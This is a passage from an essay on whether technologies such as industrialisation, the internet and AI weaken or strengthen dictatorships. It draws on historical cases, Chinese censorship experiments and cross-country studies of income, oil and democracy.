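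Fear of revolt therefore helped the reform, at least among voters, but it wasn't enough on its own. The reform raised the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, but the labourers who had rioted weren't among the new voters, and most of them didn't get the vote until 1884. The Whigs wanted to win over respectable property owners and did not want to share power with the poor.

The rioters of 1830 were in a position somewhat like that of people who lose their jobs to AI. Labour was plentiful, machines were replacing it, and a strike would have frightened few farmers. The labourers could still threaten property, whether or not anyone needed their work. But they relied on secrecy. They sent threatening letters in the name of an invented "Captain Swing", and only a few of the writers are known. A government with AI surveillance would probably have identified many more.

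### Railways, conscripts and voters

The vote may also have been a reward for fighting. Britain introduced conscription in 1916 and gave nearly all men the vote two years later. The 1918 law lowered the voting age to 19 for many men who had served in the war and barred many conscientious objectors from voting for five years.

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines why states came to need so many soldiers. Armies had long lived off the land they marched through, which could not have fed millions of men. Railways made it possible to supply an army that large. The paper uses data on 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, with 443 cases of a country at war in a particular year.

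| Century | Average army in wartime | Average share of the population in the army |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

They looked for sudden changes within each country after particular dates. After 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, armies were on average two million men larger and took in an extra 2.1% of the population. They found no clear change after 1789, which counts against the common belief that the French Revolution created the mass army by inventing "the nation in arms". Armies shrank again after 1970, about the time cruise missiles became practical, but this result is less certain because few great powers have fought wars since then.

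They also measured the technologies directly. Countries with more railway track mobilised more of their people, and countries with cruise missiles mobilised fewer. Governments expecting a war might have built extra track for their armies, which would exaggerate the effect, but other research suggests they usually took control of existing railways instead.

Onorato and his colleagues use statistics to explain the size of armies, not the right to vote. Comparing their dates for universal conscription with the history of elections suggests that conscription and the vote were only loosely linked. Prussia made conscription universal in 1813 but kept a voting system that favoured big taxpayers until 1918. Japan did so in 1873 but gave all adult men the vote only in 1925. Russia followed in 1874 and had no elected national parliament until 1906. Onorato and his colleagues also point out that rulers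 can motivate soldiers by giving everyone equal rights without giving them democracy. The Chinese Communists motivated their soldiers in the 1940s by abolishing the landlords' privileges.

The number of democracies also did not rise and fall with the size of armies. Boix (2023), in *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism*, counts 28 countries with competitive elections and votes for all men after the First World War, or 42% of independent states. By 1940 only 13 were left, just as some of the largest armies in history were going to war. In the early 2000s, three decades after armies began to shrink, about 60% of countries were democracies. A need for soldiers may help people win the vote, particularly during a long war, but many countries have since become democratic without mass armies.

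### Industrial powers without self-government

Germany, Japan and the Soviet Union built modern industry under authoritarian rule, so factories alone don't make a country democratic.

As Germany industrialised, its workers gained a better life and a large party of their own, but not control of the state. By 1913 the country produced more than twice as much steel as Britain. All men over 25 could vote for its parliament, but the chancellor answered to the emperor. Otto von Bismarck, the first chancellor, introduced insurance against sickness and accidents and then old-age pensions in the 1880s, partly to draw workers away from the socialists. In 1912 the Social Democrats won about a third of the vote and became the largest party in parliament, but they still couldn't choose the government.

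Japan's leaders dismantled feudalism deliberately. After American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, the new Meiji government abolished the lords' domains in 1871 and the samurai's remaining privileges soon afterwards. It built railways and factories to keep Japan independent. The constitution of 1889 made the emperor sovereign, and about 1% of the population could vote in the first election. Japan is probably the closest match to Amodei's comparison, since new technology did make a feudal order untenable. But the technology was foreign, and a centralised monarchy replaced the feudal order.

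In the Soviet Union, the harshest case, rapid industrialisation brought back one of the main features of serfdom by restricting peasants' freedom to leave the land. From 1928 the government forced peasants onto collective farms and used their grain to feed workers and pay for machinery. When it introduced internal passports in 1932, it withheld them from most collective farmers, who couldn't freely move to a city without one. Most had no right to a passport until the 1970s.

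All these regimes eventually fell, which is a reason for optimism. People's refusal to obey did matter in Germany, where the emperor lost his throne in 1918 after military defeat, a sailors' mutiny and strikes. But Germany was a dictatorship again within 15 years, and a far worse one. Japan became a stable democracy only after it lost a war and the United States occupied it. The Soviet Union lasted 63 years after its forced industrialisation began. Monarchy itself survived industrialisation in Britain, Sweden and Japan, though their monarchs have no political power.

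### Manchester, Detroit and Silicon Valley

Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, thinks the important factor is the kind of workers an industry needs. He divides the past two centuries into stages named after Manchester, Detroit and Silicon Valley. All three had market economies, but their industries needed different kinds of workers.

The mills of Manchester replaced craftsmen with machines that unskilled people could operate. The proportion of skilled workers in American manufacturing fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. In Britain, labour's share of national income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845, and men were shorter on average in 1850 than in 1760. The rich feared that a poor majority would vote to take their property, so they gave the vote only to people who wouldn't ask for much.

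Detroit's assembly lines needed people who could read instructions and repair machines. The average annual wage in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to over $1,600 in 1924. In England and Wales, the richest tenth's share of income fell from nearly half in 1914 to less than 30% in the late 1960s. With wages higher and incomes more equal, workers had less reason to demand a revolution and the rich were less afraid of elections. Employers needed healthy, educated workers, so they also benefited from government spending on schools and hospitals.

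Computers then took over much of the routine work that had supported the middle class. In the United States, output per hour doubled between 1975 and 2016, but the typical worker's earnings hardly rose. People with postgraduate degrees did very well. The richest 0.01% of households gave 10–15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s and 40% in 2012. Trust in politicians fell sharply and populist parties grew, but Boix found little evidence in 2023 that rich democracies were turning into dictatorships. He thinks wealth protects them, because rich people lose less by accepting higher taxes than by fighting their fellow citizens.

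Boix's stages explain why the same market economy can help or harm democracy, but the dates fit only roughly. Britain gave many working men the vote in 1867 and 1884, before Detroit's first assembly line, and the interwar collapse of democracies came well into the Detroit stage. Boix accepts that politics matters too. European industry in the late 1940s resembled that of the 1920s, but this time employers and unions agreed to share the gains from growth, and democracy lasted. Equality may also result partly from the vote, since poorer voters can elect governments that tax the rich.

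Boix (2021) applied the same reasoning to AI in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*. He thought AI would most likely replace everyone except very highly skilled workers, but he also considered a world in which it replaces all workers. AI companies that employ few people would have little reason to support schools and hospitals for everyone. But AI could also add to the wealth that protects democracy, and elected politicians would have to respond to angry voters. He considered a breakdown of democracy unlikely in rich countries. He was more worried about poorer ones, where factories that came for cheap labour might leave once robots are cheaper.

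### What carries over to AI

The industrial revolution makes it reasonable to think that AI could end a form of government, but it is poor evidence that this form will be dictatorship. Industrialisation strengthened parliament in Britain and the emperor in Japan. The dates also largely rule out the simplest version of the comparison with feudalism, in which the arrival of factories ended the rule of lords.

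The best historical argument for hope comes from the Detroit stage, when companies needed the skills of the same people who made up most of the electorate. AI might remove that need, along with what is left of the need for soldiers. The decline of mass armies since 1970 is mildly reassuring because democracies survived it, but governments and companies still needed workers throughout those years, and no industrial country has yet reached the point of needing neither workers nor soldiers.

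Some pressures on rulers don't depend on people's work. Parties may still compete for voters where fair elections exist, and crowds may still frighten property owners where the police can't identify everyone in them. Defeat by a more advanced rival also puts pressure on rulers, and it drove some of the largest reforms in Prussia, Russia and Japan. But those governments freed peasants or abolished feudal privileges partly because they needed better soldiers and more taxpayers. A dictator who falls behind in AI may need chips and electricity more than his subjects, and he could try to catch up without freeing them.

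## Earlier forecasts that information technology would undo dictatorships

Others suggested before Amodei that a new technology could make dictatorship unworkable. In the 1980s American leaders expected computers to force the Soviet bloc to open up, and from about 2000 they expected the internet to do much the same in China and the Middle East. Enough time has passed to check both forecasts.

### Photocopiers under lock and key

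George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, argued in a speech in Paris in March 1986, *The Shape, Scope, and Consequences of the Age of Information*, that communist governments faced an "agonizing choice" between allowing the freedoms that technology needed and falling further behind the West. He said that future science would depend on access to large databases, and that new products would depend on individuals who were free to take risks. Communist governments kept even photocopiers locked away. At Harvard that September, in *Progress, Freedom, and Responsibility*, Shultz asked how such governments could ever exploit the personal computer, and suggested that it might already be too late for them to catch up.

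Reagan agreed. In 1988, he warned students in Moscow that no nation could thrive without a high degree of personal freedom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Reagan to Soviets*. The newspaper's *Tide of Democracy Sweeping Over China, East Europe, Reagan Says* reports that he predicted in London in June 1989, nine days after the Chinese army crushed the Tiananmen protests, that "the David of the microchip" would bring down totalitarianism.

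Opening up is the only one of Shultz's two options that obviously threatens a ruler's power. The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in *The Weakness of the Strongmen* (2026) that authoritarian regimes can survive with little or no economic growth as long as they have cash and a loyal police force. North Korea's regime has survived decades of falling behind. The forecast holds only for rulers who care enough about falling behind to risk opening up.

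### The Soviet network that nobody built

The Soviet Union did want computers. In 1962 the mathematician Viktor Glushkov proposed a national computer network, later known as OGAS, to manage the planned economy. It would have linked a centre in Moscow to as many as 200 regional centres and 20,000 local terminals over telephone lines.

Benjamin Peters tells the story in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016). Anatoly Kitov, an army computer scientist, had already proposed in a 1959 letter that military computers should help with civilian planning. He also criticised the defence ministry in the letter, and lost his post and party membership. Glushkov's plan reached the Politburo in October 1970. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, feared that the network would give power to a rival agency, the Central Statistical Administration. He preferred simpler uses of computers, such as controlling lights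 and music to make hens lay more eggs, which he had seen on poultry farms in Minsk. Leonid Brezhnev and Alexei Kosygin, the two most powerful men in the country, were absent. The Politburo approved local computer centres but no national network, and ministries and factories went on to build separate systems that often couldn't exchange data.

Kitov's punishment fits the theory that fear keeps rulers ignorant, but Garbuzov wasn't afraid to speak and resisted only to protect his ministry. Peters points out that the American state paid researchers to cooperate on ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, while Soviet officials competed like businessmen. OGAS was also a planning tool that would have given Moscow more control over the economy if it had worked, so its failure isn't evidence that computer networks free people.

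### Chernobyl and the end of the Soviet Union

Five weeks after Shultz's Paris speech, on 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. Officials evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat the following afternoon but announced the accident to the rest of the country only on the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout and Sweden had asked Moscow for an explanation. Kiev held its May Day parade as usual, and Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, didn't speak about the accident on television until 14 May.

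Secrecy had also contributed to the explosion. Soviet specialists had known since 1983 that inserting the control rods could briefly increase the reactor's power, but the operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous this was.

Gorbachev had already begun his policy of glasnost, or openness. The Chernobyl accident gave him a reason to extend it, since officials had misled him as well as the public. In 2006 he wrote that the accident was perhaps the real cause of the Soviet collapse, but he had a motive to say so, because the main alternative explanation is his own reforms.

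The Soviet collapse had many other causes. The price of oil roughly halved in 1986, which left the government short of money to import grain. Gorbachev allowed contested elections in 1989 and refused to send troops to save the communist governments of eastern Europe. The Baltic republics, Ukraine and finally Russia itself turned against the union. Hardliners tried to reverse these changes with a coup in August 1991, but failed.

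Computers played a small direct part. During the coup, the Relcom computer network carried news that the plotters had kept off television, but few Soviet citizens had a computer, and most of the public had followed glasnost in newspapers and on television. Shultz was right that technological backwardness worried Soviet leaders and encouraged reform. But Gorbachev chose to reform, and a leader who had accepted backwardness might have kept power longer.

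### China took the computers

Shultz had called China "a fascinating test of whether a once-closed society can be opened". The Communist Party allowed private companies and foreign investment but not a rival party. By 1986 it was sending more than 15,000 students a year to the United States. By 2016 China had more than 721 million internet users (Chen and Yang 2018, *The Impact of Media Censorship*). The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek has since trained its V4 model entirely on Huawei's chips.

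China therefore avoided the choice that Shultz thought every closed society faced. It allowed people to trade, study and start companies, which its industry needed, but not to organise against the government. The best defence of Shultz's forecast is that China borrowed heavily from open societies and still buys American chips because it can't make enough of its own. But this would only show that some countries have to be open, since a dictatorship can buy what they produce.

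### Nailing Jell-O to the wall

In March 2000, President Bill Clinton was trying to persuade Congress to normalise trade with China, which was about to join the World Trade Organization. The number of internet addresses in China had grown from 2 million to 9 million in a year. In his *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*, Clinton wished the Chinese government luck in controlling the internet, which he said was like trying to nail Jell-O to the wall.

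Clinton made a more serious argument in the same speech, though the joke has overshadowed it. The Chinese state had been most people's employer, landlord and shopkeeper. As its factories closed and people found private jobs, it would have fewer ways to punish them, and Clinton expected them to demand a greater say. He added that trade didn't guarantee political reform. Kotkin still accepts part of this reasoning. He thinks control over jobs, housing and school places can give a regime more power than its police do, and that private business can in theory make people less dependent on the state. But regimes have learned to put pressure on large private employers too.

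Hopes that the internet would undo dictatorships peaked in 2011. Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, gave her speech *Internet Rights and Wrongs* four days after protesters forced out Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. His government had cut off the internet for five days, but people kept organising with flyers, fax machines and dial-up modems. Clinton credited the protesters rather than Twitter, and recalled that Iran's Revolutionary Guard had used online profiles to track down demonstrators in 2009.

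Clinton still thought that censorship couldn't last. Trade, friendship and politics all use the same internet, so a government that blocks political content also loses business and ideas. She called this the "dictator's dilemma" (Memmott, 2011, *Clinton*), although Wintrobe had used that phrase for a ruler's ignorance of what his subjects think. Tunisia supported her view at the time. Its president had fallen a month earlier, even though its online censorship had been as strict as China's, she said in remarks reported by the broadcaster RFE/RL.

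The gains didn't last. Egypt's army took power in 2013, and a later Tunisian president suspended parliament in 2021. Kotkin describes how authoritarian governments recovered by calling foreign-funded groups traitors, using tax inspections to disqualify opposition candidates and spending "staggering resources" on surveillance and censorship of the internet. Hillary Clinton was right that censorship was expensive, but she underestimated how much rulers would spend on it.

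China also found a way to keep the internet useful for business without letting it spread much forbidden politics. During Chen and Yang's research, its filter, the Great Firewall, blocked Google, Facebook, YouTube and nine of the world's 20 most popular news sites. Companies that needed foreign websites could use a virtual private network (VPN), which carries traffic past the filter. The government interrupted some of the cheaper VPNs during the annual session of its parliament but tolerated them for most of the year. Some VPNs were free and others cost up to $25 a month, yet only about 3% of internet users regularly bought one. By 2017 the ten busiest websites in China were all Chinese.

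### What the censors removed

Chinese censors also deleted much less than outsiders had assumed. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts collected about 11 million posts from nearly 1,400 social media sites in the first half of 2011 for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). Their software downloaded posts soon after they appeared and later checked whether they were still online. Censors had removed about 13%.

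Chinese censors usually left up harsh criticism of leaders and policies. They concentrated on posts about events that could bring crowds together, and deleted these whether the writers supported or attacked the government. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in Japan, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation caused a rush to buy it in Zhejiang province. Censors removed posts about the rumour even though it had nothing to do with the government. King, Pan and Roberts confirmed the pattern in a second study, published in 2014, by submitting their own posts to 100 sites.

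This makes sense given Kuran's group of ten people, who each wait for others to protest first. The censor only has to keep the second person from learning that the first has begun, and doesn't have to change anyone's opinion. Some scholars whom Chen and Yang cite argue that Beijing deliberately allows some criticism because it helps the central government learn about grievances and address them. If they are right, the internet has eased the ruler's information problem.

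The 11 million posts date from 2011, before Xi Jinping took power, and criticism has become riskier under him. From 2013, a person could get up to three years in prison for a defamatory post that others shared 500 times.

### Free access for Beijing students

Chen and Yang tested whether more people would turn against the government if they could get past the filter. In November 2015 they surveyed 1,807 students at two universities in Beijing, set aside 331 who already used a VPN or a similar tool, and divided the rest at random.

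| What the students received | Number of students |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 185 |
| Encouragement to read foreign news, but no access to it | 328 |
| Free access for 18 months | 313 |
| Free access and encouragement | 650 |

The free access was a fast VPN worth $25 a month. The encouragement lasted four months. For the first two, students received newsletters about blocked news sites. They then got four quizzes that paid $2.50 for a correct answer, which they could find on the front page of the *New York Times*' Chinese edition.

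Access alone had almost no effect. Only 55% of these students activated the VPN, while 86% of those who won a free video-streaming account activated theirs. About a quarter of those who activated the VPN hardly used it, and fewer than 5% of the active users, or at most about six of the 313 students, regularly read foreign news.

The newsletters made little difference either, but the quizzes worked. Students who had activated the VPN spent 5.6 minutes a week on the *New York Times* site while the quizzes lasted, and they kept reading after the payments stopped. By comparison, the newspaper's American subscribers averaged only 12.9 minutes a week on its site. When the Panama Papers, a leak of documents about offshore wealth, became news, the students' reading time rose to more than two and a half times its usual level. At the end of the experiment, 23% of the encouraged students paid to keep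 their access.

They also came to know more about censored events, expect lower economic growth and feel less satisfied with the government. On a scale that combined all the survey measures, the median student who had received access and encouragement moved from the 47th percentile to the 55th. More of them planned to study abroad, but they were no more likely to protest.

Students didn't think foreign news was worth their time until they had read some. Fear doesn't seem to have kept them from reading it. They knew that the VPN recorded their browsing, and most of them still used it to visit pornographic sites. Before the experiment, 68.9% said openly that they did not completely trust the central government. When Chen and Yang used a method that concealed individual answers, the figure was 69.7%. At least in this group, people weren't hiding their doubts in the way Kuran's theory predicts.

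News didn't spread far, either. If a student had read about a censored event, a roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it. If everyone passed on news at that rate, each informed person would need at least eight contacts as close as a roommate for the news to keep spreading by itself. Chen and Yang's own simulation suggests that censorship would survive even if many more students got free access, but that encouraging all of them to use it would eventually inform the whole student population.

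The American Economic Association quotes Yang as concluding, "We need to tell people where to look." But the study covered mostly elite students, and about a quarter dropped out before the last survey, though at similar rates in each group. A government that noticed such a programme spreading would also try to stop it.

### A private AI under a dictatorship

In his interview with Patel, Amodei said that social media and the internet had not weakened dictatorships as people had hoped, and he wondered whether AI could. He suggested that everyone in an authoritarian country might have an AI model that defended them from surveillance, and that the regime couldn't take it away without losing power. The milder version of this hope is that rulers would have to tolerate private AI to stay in power, while the more radical one is that AI would have a "dissolving effect" on authoritarian structures.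 He didn't know if it would work but thought it was worth trying.

Much depends on who runs the computers. If a chatbot runs in a Chinese datacenter, the police could get a record of every question, which would often reveal more than a search history because people tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and plans. China's firewall can block a chatbot hosted in California. Amodei opposes selling chips and datacenters to China, so he can't rely on friendly operators running datacenters inside the country.

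An open model running on a personal laptop is much harder to control. It works without an internet connection, and people can share it on memory sticks, much as Russians in the 1980s traded smuggled videotapes, which Shultz said cost up to 300 rubles in Moscow. The Insider describes regimes that run surveillance software on isolated machines so that the US government can't monitor it, and citizens could hide from their own police in the same way. But a laptop can't run as capable a model as the state's datacenters can, and having a private model doesn't stop street cameras from recording its owner's face.

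Regimes can also license models. Since August 2023 China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to follow "core socialist values". It can enforce this rule easily against a few large companies, but less easily against people who copy model files. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a downloadable version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. But the 3% of internet users who bought VPNs never threatened the Communist Party, and a regime doesn't have to find every copy of a model either.

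AI has its best chance of spreading censored information better than the internet did if people want it for other reasons. Students who ignored foreign news would still like help with essays and computer code. If one of them asked an uncensored assistant whether to buy shares in a property company, it could mention debts that the newspapers had hidden, without her having to look for a blocked website. The assistant would provide the encouragement that Chen and Yang had to pay for. Blocking it might also backfire. William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts found that when China suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got tools to bypass the filter and then visited other blocked sites for the first time. But a government-licensed assistant that was free and good at essays would satisfy most of the same demand, and few of its users would notice the facts it left out.

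Better-informed people would still have to act together. A private AI can tell its owner the truth about the government, but not how many neighbours would join a protest. A network of such assistants might find out, for instance by asking each person to agree to protest only if 10,000 others also agreed. The network would need a connection that the government couldn't cut (Egypt's government cut internet access in 2011) and a way to check that the police hadn't faked many of the 10,000 participants.

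## Cross-country statistics on wealth, natural resources and democracy

Prussia, Japan and China developed differently, and a few national histories can't show what usually happens. Social scientists therefore compare a hundred or more countries over several decades. They score each country's level of democracy every year, record its income or oil production, and check whether changes in one tend to come before changes in the other.

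It is hard to tell from these statistics what caused what. Rich countries are mostly democratic, but that could be because wealth brings democracy, democracy brings wealth, or something older, such as the way a colony was governed, led to both. No country has yet had an economy in which AI does most of the work, so these studies can't test the claims about AI directly. Research on oil states comes closest, because oil can pay for a government while employing very few people.

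### Does getting rich bring democracy?

In 1959 the American sociologist Seymour Martin Lipset observed that richer, more industrial and better educated countries were more likely to be democracies. The pattern is strong. According to *Democracy, Development and the International System*, income per person is enough to predict correctly whether a country was democratic in 76% of annual observations after the Second World War and 91% before the First. (The second figure is less impressive than it looks. Few countries were democratic before 1914, so anyone who guessed "not a democracy" every time would also have scored well.)

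Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, pointed out that two processes could explain why rich countries are more often democracies. Dictatorships might become democracies as they grow rich, or democracies might start for various reasons but last longer in rich countries. Przeworski and Limongi counted how often each kind of government fell in 135 countries between 1950 and 1990.

| Income per person (1985 dollars) | Dictatorships that became democracies, per year | Democracies that became dictatorships, per year |
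|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 0.7% | 12.5% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 2.5% | 5.7% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 1.6% | 3.3% |
| 4,001–5,000 | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 5,001–6,000 | 6.4% | 0.9% |
| 6,001–7,000 | 6.3% | 0.8% |
| Over 7,000 | 3.3% | 0% |

Democracies in the poorest group of countries had an expected life of eight years. No democracy fell in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975 ($6,055). The figures for dictatorships are less regular, and the figures for the richest dictatorships are based on only three transitions.

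Longer survival could produce Lipset's pattern without any help from the other process. Suppose that 2% of dictatorships become democracies each year, whatever their income. In the long run, the share of countries that are democracies is

rate at which dictatorships fall ÷ (rate at which dictatorships fall + rate at which democracies fall).

With the poorest group's rate for democracies, this gives a democratic share of 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.125), or about 14%. Above $5,000, where 0.23% of democracies fell each year, the share is about 90%, so the large majority of rich countries would be democracies even if wealth did not make dictatorships more likely to fall.

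The same reasoning makes individual success stories less convincing. Taiwan was a poor dictatorship in 1961 and rich by the time it democratised in the 1990s. But a dictatorship with a 2% chance of falling each year has about an even chance of falling within 34 years, even if its people stay poor. Singapore was richer than Taiwan in 1990, and Przeworski and Limongi still classed it as a dictatorship.

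Boix and Stokes (2003), in *Endogenous Democratization*, replied that starting in 1950 left out the most important cases. Of the 20 countries that entered the data with incomes above $4,000, 17 were already democracies. If wealth had helped to make them democratic, a study that began in 1950 would have missed it. They extended the data back to 1850 and found that before 1925 a dictatorship's yearly chance of becoming a democracy rose from less than 5% at an income of $1,000 to more than 20% at $3,500. After 1945 income made little difference. (They counted a country as democratic if at least half of its men could vote, so many of these early democracies excluded all women.)

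Przeworski and Limongi had suggested that people in rich countries have less to gain from fighting for total power, because extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty. Boix and Stokes also objected to this theory, showing that by the same reasoning a rich dictator should be more willing to risk an election.

Outside pressure may partly explain why income had only a weak effect on dictatorships after 1945. The Soviet Union prevented East Germany and Czechoslovakia from becoming democracies, however rich they grew. Boix and Stokes's estimate of how much income weakens dictatorships roughly doubled when they left out countries under Soviet control, and roughly tripled when they also left out oil-rich countries.

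### Comparing each country with itself

*Income and Democracy* (Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues, 2008) presented the strongest challenge to Lipset. The United States is richer and more democratic than Colombia, but the two countries also differ in their colonial past, religion and much else. A better test of whether income matters is whether Colombia became more democratic when it became richer.

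Economists use "fixed effects" to compare each country with its own baseline. Suppose one country has a democracy score of 0.9 whether its income is $20,000 or $40,000, and another has a score of 0.3 whether its income is $2,000 or $4,000. On a single chart, the four points make it look as if higher income brings democracy. With fixed effects, the estimated effect of income is zero, because neither country's score changed when its income doubled.

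In simplified form, Acemoglu and his colleagues estimated

democracy now = α × democracy five years ago + γ × income five years ago + country's baseline + world trend + error.

Here α (alpha) measures how much a country's political system persists, and γ (gamma) measures the effect of the logarithm of income. Data from 150 countries between 1960 and 2000 gave a γ of 0.072 without the baselines. That effect is small, since 10% more income would raise a country's score by less than 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the gap between the United States and Colombia was 0.5. With the baselines, γ fell to 0.010, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

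Income may still have an effect. The margin of error on the second estimate is about 0.07 either way, so the true figure could be anywhere from –0.06 to 0.08, which just includes the original 0.072. Some of their other methods did rule out an effect that large. They also found no link between growth and democracy over the whole twentieth century, though they had suitable data for only 37 countries.

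Fixed effects can also hide slow changes. If wealth takes two centuries to change a country's politics, most of that change will look like a permanent trait of the country in 40 years of data. Acemoglu and colleagues found that countries that grew richer over the past 500 years also became more democratic. They think events such as colonisation set some countries on a path towards both wealth and democracy and others towards poverty and dictatorship, but they admit that a very slow effect of income is also possible.

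Economists still disagree about the method. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that the method was bound to make the effect of income look insignificant, and that a small change to it reveals a strong effect. In *Income and the eventual rise of democracy*, Debowicz et al. (2025) kept the fixed effects but allowed the effect of income to differ between rich and poor countries. They found that political rights improve after economic growth in richer countries and after economic contractions in poorer ones. These effects can cancel out in a study that estimates a single effect for all countries. Cervellati, Meyerheim and Sunde (2025), in *Income, Democracy, and Growth*, think that the start of sustained growth matters more than the level of income. As people gain skills and savings, they have less reason to quarrel with the elite over what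 it owns, so the elite has less reason to resist democracy.

That last explanation might not apply to growth from AI, which could make people's skills less valuable. None of these studies suggests that a dictatorship will reliably become a democracy because AI has made it richer.

### How safe are rich democracies?

The evidence that wealth protects democracies is stronger, but it mainly concerns complete collapses, and democracies can weaken a great deal without collapsing. *Democratic decline is a global phenomenon, even in wealthy nations* (Dean, 2024) describes a study in which political scientists identified nearly 40 countries where democracy had declined since 1990. Half of them, including the United States, were above the level of wealth that once seemed to make a democracy safe.

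*Why Democracies Survive* examines democratic breakdowns between 1920 and 2019 and is more optimistic. It concludes that electoral democracy will probably last in nearly all wealthy countries, with a few exceptions such as Turkey. But this conclusion applies to countries whose wealth comes from industry, not from oil or minerals. If AI replaces most industrial workers, it is unclear which group rich countries would belong to.

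How a country shares its wealth seems to matter as well. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) found that inequality is one of the best predictors of where and when democracy erodes, even in rich countries with long democratic histories. An AI boom that doubled average income but gave nearly all the gains to the owners of a few companies could therefore make a democracy less secure.

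### Income that needs few workers

Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half of their income from oil. That was reasonable for a study of economic development, but it excluded the countries whose economies are most like one run by AI. The idea of the intelligence curse is also modeled on these countries.

The political scientist Michael Ross started the modern debate with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001). Using data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997, he found that countries that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income, religion and location in the Middle East. He found evidence for three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also afford more police and soldiers. Finally, an oil boom creates few factory and office jobs, so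 fewer people gain the education and organisation that help them press for democracy.

Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They argued that Ross had mostly compared different countries with each other, and that dependence on oil may be a result of bad government. A dictator who scares off every other industry will end up with an economy that depends on oil, even if he has little of it. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, using data going back to 1800. Countries did not become more authoritarian as they relied more on oil and minerals, and in many of the tests they became slightly more democratic.

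Jørgen Andersen and Ross answered in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil depends on who gets the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies controlled most of the oil industry in developing countries and kept much of the profit. Then governments from Algeria to Venezuela took over their oilfields. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, Andersen and Ross found that oil had made dictatorships less likely to become democracies, but only since about 1980. The change did not show up in the full dataset because a century of the data came from before the takeovers.

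Kevin Tsui tried to separate the effect of oil from that of bad government by studying oil discoveries, since a dictator can't choose how much oil lies under his country. In *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011), he estimated that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly Iraq's original endowment, leaves a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after 30 years. However, a dictator can still decide how hard to look for oil, and very few countries have found 100 billion barrels.

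On balance, oil has probably helped dictators stay in power since the 1970s, but only where they controlled the revenue. A ruler who rents AI from an American company is like a king in the 1950s whose oil belonged to foreigners, because most of the profit goes abroad, though he may still save money by replacing clerks and policemen with AI. A government that owns the datacenters and sells their services would be closer to Saudi Arabia today, which controls its oil revenue.

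The comparison with oil breaks down in several places:

- **Customers.** An oil state sells to foreigners, so it can earn money even if its own people are too poor to buy anything. A company that sells AI services mainly at home needs customers who can pay, and this gives people some influence even if nobody needs their work. They would lose it if the company exported its services or worked mainly for the government.
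- **Workers.** Oil pays soldiers, teachers and nurses but can't do their jobs, as AI might. Even the richest oil states still employ large numbers of people, so their record may understate the danger.
- **Ownership.** Most oil states own their oil, while private companies own most advanced AI. Governments would have to tax these companies or take them over before they could live on the earnings.

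Norway shows that oil doesn't have to weaken a democracy. It had a parliamentary government from 1884 and votes for all men and women from 1913, more than half a century before the discovery of its first big oilfield in 1969. By then, its voters could insist on a share of the money. The government puts most of its oil revenue into a national savings fund and taxes wages heavily, so it still depends on people who work. A democracy that receives a windfall from AI could set up a similar fund, but it couldn't rely on taxing wages if few people earned wages.

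### Do dictatorships grow more slowly?

If the argument from error correction is right, dictatorships should perform worse than democracies. The simplest test is to look at economic growth, but comparing a country's growth before and after it becomes a democracy can mislead, because dictatorships often fall during a slump and the economy might have recovered under any government.

In *Democracy Does Cause Growth* (2019), Acemoglu, Suresh Naidu, Pascual Restrepo and Robinson dealt with this by comparing countries that became democracies with countries that had similar recent growth but did not. They also drew on democracy's tendency to spread in regional waves, as it did in Latin America in the 1980s, because part of the pressure for change then came from neighbouring countries and not from a country's own slump. They found that a country that becomes a democracy is about 20% richer after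 25 years than it would have been as a dictatorship.

This works out at about 0.7% of extra growth a year. That is a large gain for the public, but a dictator can easily survive without it, and few of his subjects would notice the difference from year to year. The study also can't show that better error correction caused the extra growth. In the study, democracies also invested more, educated more children and had less unrest, and a dictatorship might use AI to make up for some of these disadvantages.

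Later work suggests that the benefit depends on circumstances. Cervellati and colleagues found that democracy does more for the economy when it arrives after sustained growth has begun. In *The Political U*, Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio (2026) extended the 2019 method to hybrid regimes, which fall between dictatorship and democracy, and reported that such regimes have economic costs of their own. A dictator who opens up only partway may therefore not get the economic benefits of freedom.

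### Growth figures and lights at night

All these studies rely on growth figures that governments publish about themselves. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), the economist Luis Martínez checked these figures against satellite measurements of light at night. Countries usually get brighter as their economies grow, because people build more houses, roads and factories. A dictator who invents a growth figure can't easily alter an American satellite's measurements to match.

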